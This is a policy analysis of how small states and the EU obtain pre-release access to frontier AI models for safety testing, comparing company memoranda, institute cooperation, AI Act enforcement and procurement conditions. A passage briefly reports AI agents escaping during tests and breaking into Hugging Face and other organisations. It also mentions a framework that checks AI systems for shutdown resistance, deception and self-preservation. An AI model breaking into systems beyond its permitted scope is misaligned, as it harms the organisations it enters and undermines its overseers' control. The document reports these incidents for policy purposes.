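| Britain | Largely, it seems | Often deep and before release, but interrupted in September 2026 | Companies have repaired safeguards; no known delay to a release |
| Australia | No tests with a company announced | None promised in the published texts | Nothing known |
| Singapore | Yes, for models on sale, including tests in several languages | No priority before release | Nothing known |
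| Japan | Yes, in joint tests with other institutes | Unclear; Anthropic has hinted at early access | Nothing known |
| South Korea | Agreed to evaluations in Korean; unclear who designs them | Unclear | Nothing known |
| Greece, Malta and Chile | No testing announced | Ordinary products only | Nothing known |
| UAE and Norway | No testing announced | No access or computing capacity for testers announced | Nothing known |

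There is good evidence from Britain that these agreements give states influence over testing, but very little from elsewhere. This may change, since most of the other agreements are less than eighteen months old and several of the institutes are new.

### Institutes that share what they learn

Small institutes can divide the work of testing among themselves, which may be a cheaper way to gain expertise than signing with a company. Australia made such agreements with Canada in March 2026 and with Britain in May 2026.

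Under the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' publicly available *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (2026), cooperation "may include" joint research, staff exchanges between the two institutes, and sharing information on risks, methods and evaluations. Like the company memoranda, it has no legal force, and most of its areas of cooperation are optional.

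The memorandum does set deadlines. The two governments "will" each name the officials in charge within 30 days and write a joint workplan within 180 days. If the memorandum took effect when it was published on 5 March, the workplan was due by about 1 September. The two sides settle disputes by consultation. Four weeks later, the same department signed an agreement with Anthropic that has no deadlines or dispute procedure. Its officials already knew how to write such clauses, so they either didn't ask for them or didn't get them.

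How much information the Canadian and Australian institutes can share depends on how they obtained it. If Canadian testers find that a chatbot on public sale gives dangerous medical advice in French, they can tell Australia, which can check for the same fault in English. Both sides are expected to keep what they receive confidential, so Australia would need to notify Canada before passing the finding on.

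If the finding concerns an unreleased model that a company showed the Canadians under a confidentiality agreement, the memorandum would not release Canada from that agreement. The memorandum also doesn't authorise the two governments to share classified material, which could prevent them from sharing the most serious findings about cyberattacks or weapons.

The text doesn't mention sharing access to models, and an institute could hardly share it on its own. When a company gives testers an account for an unreleased model, the company decides who may log in, so Australia would have to ask the company for its own account.

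The Australian Government has published only an overview of its agreement with Britain. According to the overview, the two countries "aim to" share information about emerging capabilities and good testing practice, do joint research, and support the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the group of government institutes that ran the 2025 exercise on AI agents. The overview doesn't mention shared access to models.

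Pooling therefore helps most with choosing and designing tests. It helps less with access, and hardly at all with the power to act on a result, which national institutes still lack. Ten institutes could publish a joint warning that a company would find harder to ignore than a warning from one, but without that power they couldn't stop a release.

The institutes could bargain together. A company might refuse Australia alone, but would find it more awkward to refuse a joint request from Australia, Canada, Japan and Singapore for two weeks' access to each new model. There is no public sign that they have tried. A Chatham House paper, which Schwab and colleagues summarise, argues that serious global coordination is blocked while private firms hold the data on what models can do, and will probably become possible only after a cross-border AI crisis.

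In September 2026, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, called for countries to work together on testing frontier models. According to The News International's *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks* (2026), she also planned to invite the main companies to talks about slowing development.

### The EU's power to demand access

The European Union can require by law what the memoranda leave to the companies' goodwill. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. Its main powers are to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*). It can also restrict a model's access to the European market and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU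 can now inspect AI models*).

Such powers are rare. Of the 136 provisions on evaluating AI that Schwab and colleagues found, only six were in binding law, and 90 allowed or required self-assessment. South Korea may have the nearest equivalent to the EU's rules. Schwab and colleagues name a Korean law as one of two that impose evaluation on a model's developer, although their summary counts no such duty outside the EU. The study covers only what the rules require, which can differ a good deal from what happens in practice.

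So far, the EU has obtained access to models mostly by negotiating. Anthropic released Mythos 5 to selected partners in June 2026, and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, got it about three months later (Euronews, *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later*, 2026). A spokesman credited "constructive engagement with Anthropic" (The New Indian Express, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, 2026). ENISA already had OpenAI's latest models. The EU's new powers may have helped, but Britain had obtained an earlier Mythos model in April without any such powers.

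The first real test of the law concerns AI agents that escaped in the summer of 2026. An OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model got into three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report relayed in Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation, and how companies monitor the use of their models. No smaller state outside the EU could have insisted on an answer in this way.

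On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open that month or be delayed until January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Officials wanted more detail about the break-ins, including whether they had affected any organisation based in the EU. The Commission would confirm only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

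It could still lose on legal grounds, because the AI Act exempts research and both break-ins happened during tests. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but legal experts doubt that the Act covers this. The answer may decide many cases. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reported in September that Google had disclosed a similar incident, in which a Gemini model entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test.

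The office's model evaluation unit is also small, with 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Martino Lena adds that the companies still largely decide what "safe" means and when they have tested enough. She proposes a public list of these choices so that the office can at least see what each company decided.

The main benefit for a small member state is enforcement without having to build an institute. Malta's scheme with OpenAI has no announced provision for testing, but if OpenAI ignores a request from the Commission, it risks a fine far larger than what Malta spends on subscriptions. Greece and Estonia benefit in the same way.

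Small EU member states get much less say over what the AI Office tests, because the powers belong to the Commission. If Malta wanted to know how ChatGPT behaves in Maltese, it could run ordinary tests itself, but it would have to persuade the AI Office to do anything deeper. Small member states have more influence over what the EU does as a whole. Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside frontier companies, according to Martino Lena. Ancsy (2026) reported in *Tanács Zoltán* that on 1 December Hungary's technology minister, Zoltán Tanács, urged the EU to take a united position and seek an international agreement. If other members adopted Hungary's proposal, it would bring European testers closer to unreleased models than any published memorandum does.

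Countries outside the EU may benefit a little too, though researchers disagree about how much. Schwab and colleagues attribute to Christoph the argument that a company can sell the same model everywhere and prepare the extra paperwork only for Europe. Iradukunda replies that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and that making a separate model for each market would be expensive. Both can be right, because if the AI Office makes a company fix a flaw in a model, Chileans will probably get the fixed model, but they won't get the report the company files in Brussels.

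### Conditions on buying and building

A government without the EU's legal powers can still set conditions when a company wants something from it, as Japan does through purchasing. According to Schwab and colleagues, Japan's 2026 guideline on generative AI requires government suppliers to meet testing standards set out in check sheets, with one check before release and another after any major update to the model. Only companies that sell to the state have to meet these conditions, but Japan's published terms with Anthropic cannot guarantee that Anthropic will meet similar ones.

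New South Wales requires its own agencies to use a framework for assessing whether an AI system resists being shut down or shows signs of deception, collusion or self-preservation. An agency that wanted to build a service on Claude would have to test for these behaviours or get evidence from Anthropic. A national government could copy the framework without negotiating with anyone.

Neither method gives testers access to an unreleased model, and a small buyer has little power to demand it. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* recommends that middle powers pool what they can't afford separately and use binding, reciprocal procurement. If ten countries required the same safety tests before buying, a company would have good reason to run them.

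Governments could similarly make access for testers a condition of approving data centres, but none appears to have done so. The closest example is Australia's plan to build its data-centre Expectations into its screening of foreign investments, though those Expectations don't cover testing.

Countries with cheap power may be able to ask AI companies for more. Chatham House thinks energy could plausibly be the main bottleneck for AI by 2030, and that it may give middle powers more leverage than anything else they can offer. The Gulf states have cheap fossil fuels, while Canada, Sweden and Finland have cool climates that reduce the energy a data centre needs. A host still has to be careful, since the company can build elsewhere. OpenAI's pause in Britain shows how easily a company can change its plans, although energy prices there were high. A country with surplus hydropower would be in a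 better position.

### Bargaining for supply or for safety

Much of the recent research on middle powers is about how they can keep using the best models if the US government or a company restricts access. Testing those models is a different problem, and advice for one doesn't always help with the other.

Anton Leicht wants middle powers to strengthen their negotiating position. In *Import Imperatives*, he warns against assuming that frontier AI will always be available somewhere, and against concluding that every country should build its own. According to Reed's summary of a discussion with him, Leicht prefers a division of labour among allies, in which the United States builds the models and its partners supply data centres, advanced manufacturing and other inputs. A partner might offer computing capacity in return for guaranteed access. If Washington restricted access anyway, Leicht thinks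 the allies' only real protection would be to build a frontier model together, at a cost of about US$500 billion.

Chatham House also describes close alignment with one superpower as the most coherent path for many middle powers, because they would get guaranteed access and lower costs in return. But a country that has committed to one side can't easily threaten to leave. Lawfare points out that the Trump administration has already linked access to American AI to unrelated trade demands, and advises middle powers to expect more of this.

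An alternative supplier would help with that problem. ORF Middle East argues that Chinese open models are now good enough for most business uses, at a fraction of the price, and that middle powers should plan how they would switch. That would give a ministry more leverage in price negotiations, but it would do little for testers who need to examine the newest American model, because testing a Chinese model doesn't show how the American one will behave.

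Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, is more optimistic. She argues that middle powers with technical ability and diplomatic flexibility can broker between the United States and China, partly because nobody fully understands the systems in dispute. Singapore seems to be doing this on a modest scale by helping to lead joint tests with other governments. Such a broker can shape the methods that others use, though it still depends on the companies for early access.

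Schwab and colleagues report Leicht's view that middle powers' efforts to constrain frontier development through regulation were always marginal and are now counterproductive. He may be too pessimistic about Europe if the Commission opens its investigations. But his advice on bargaining is useful to governments that care about safety, because a deal that trades computing capacity for access could cover testers as well as users. It would need separate clauses for the two, since a guaranteed right to buy the finished model gives a testing institute no more than any other customer gets.
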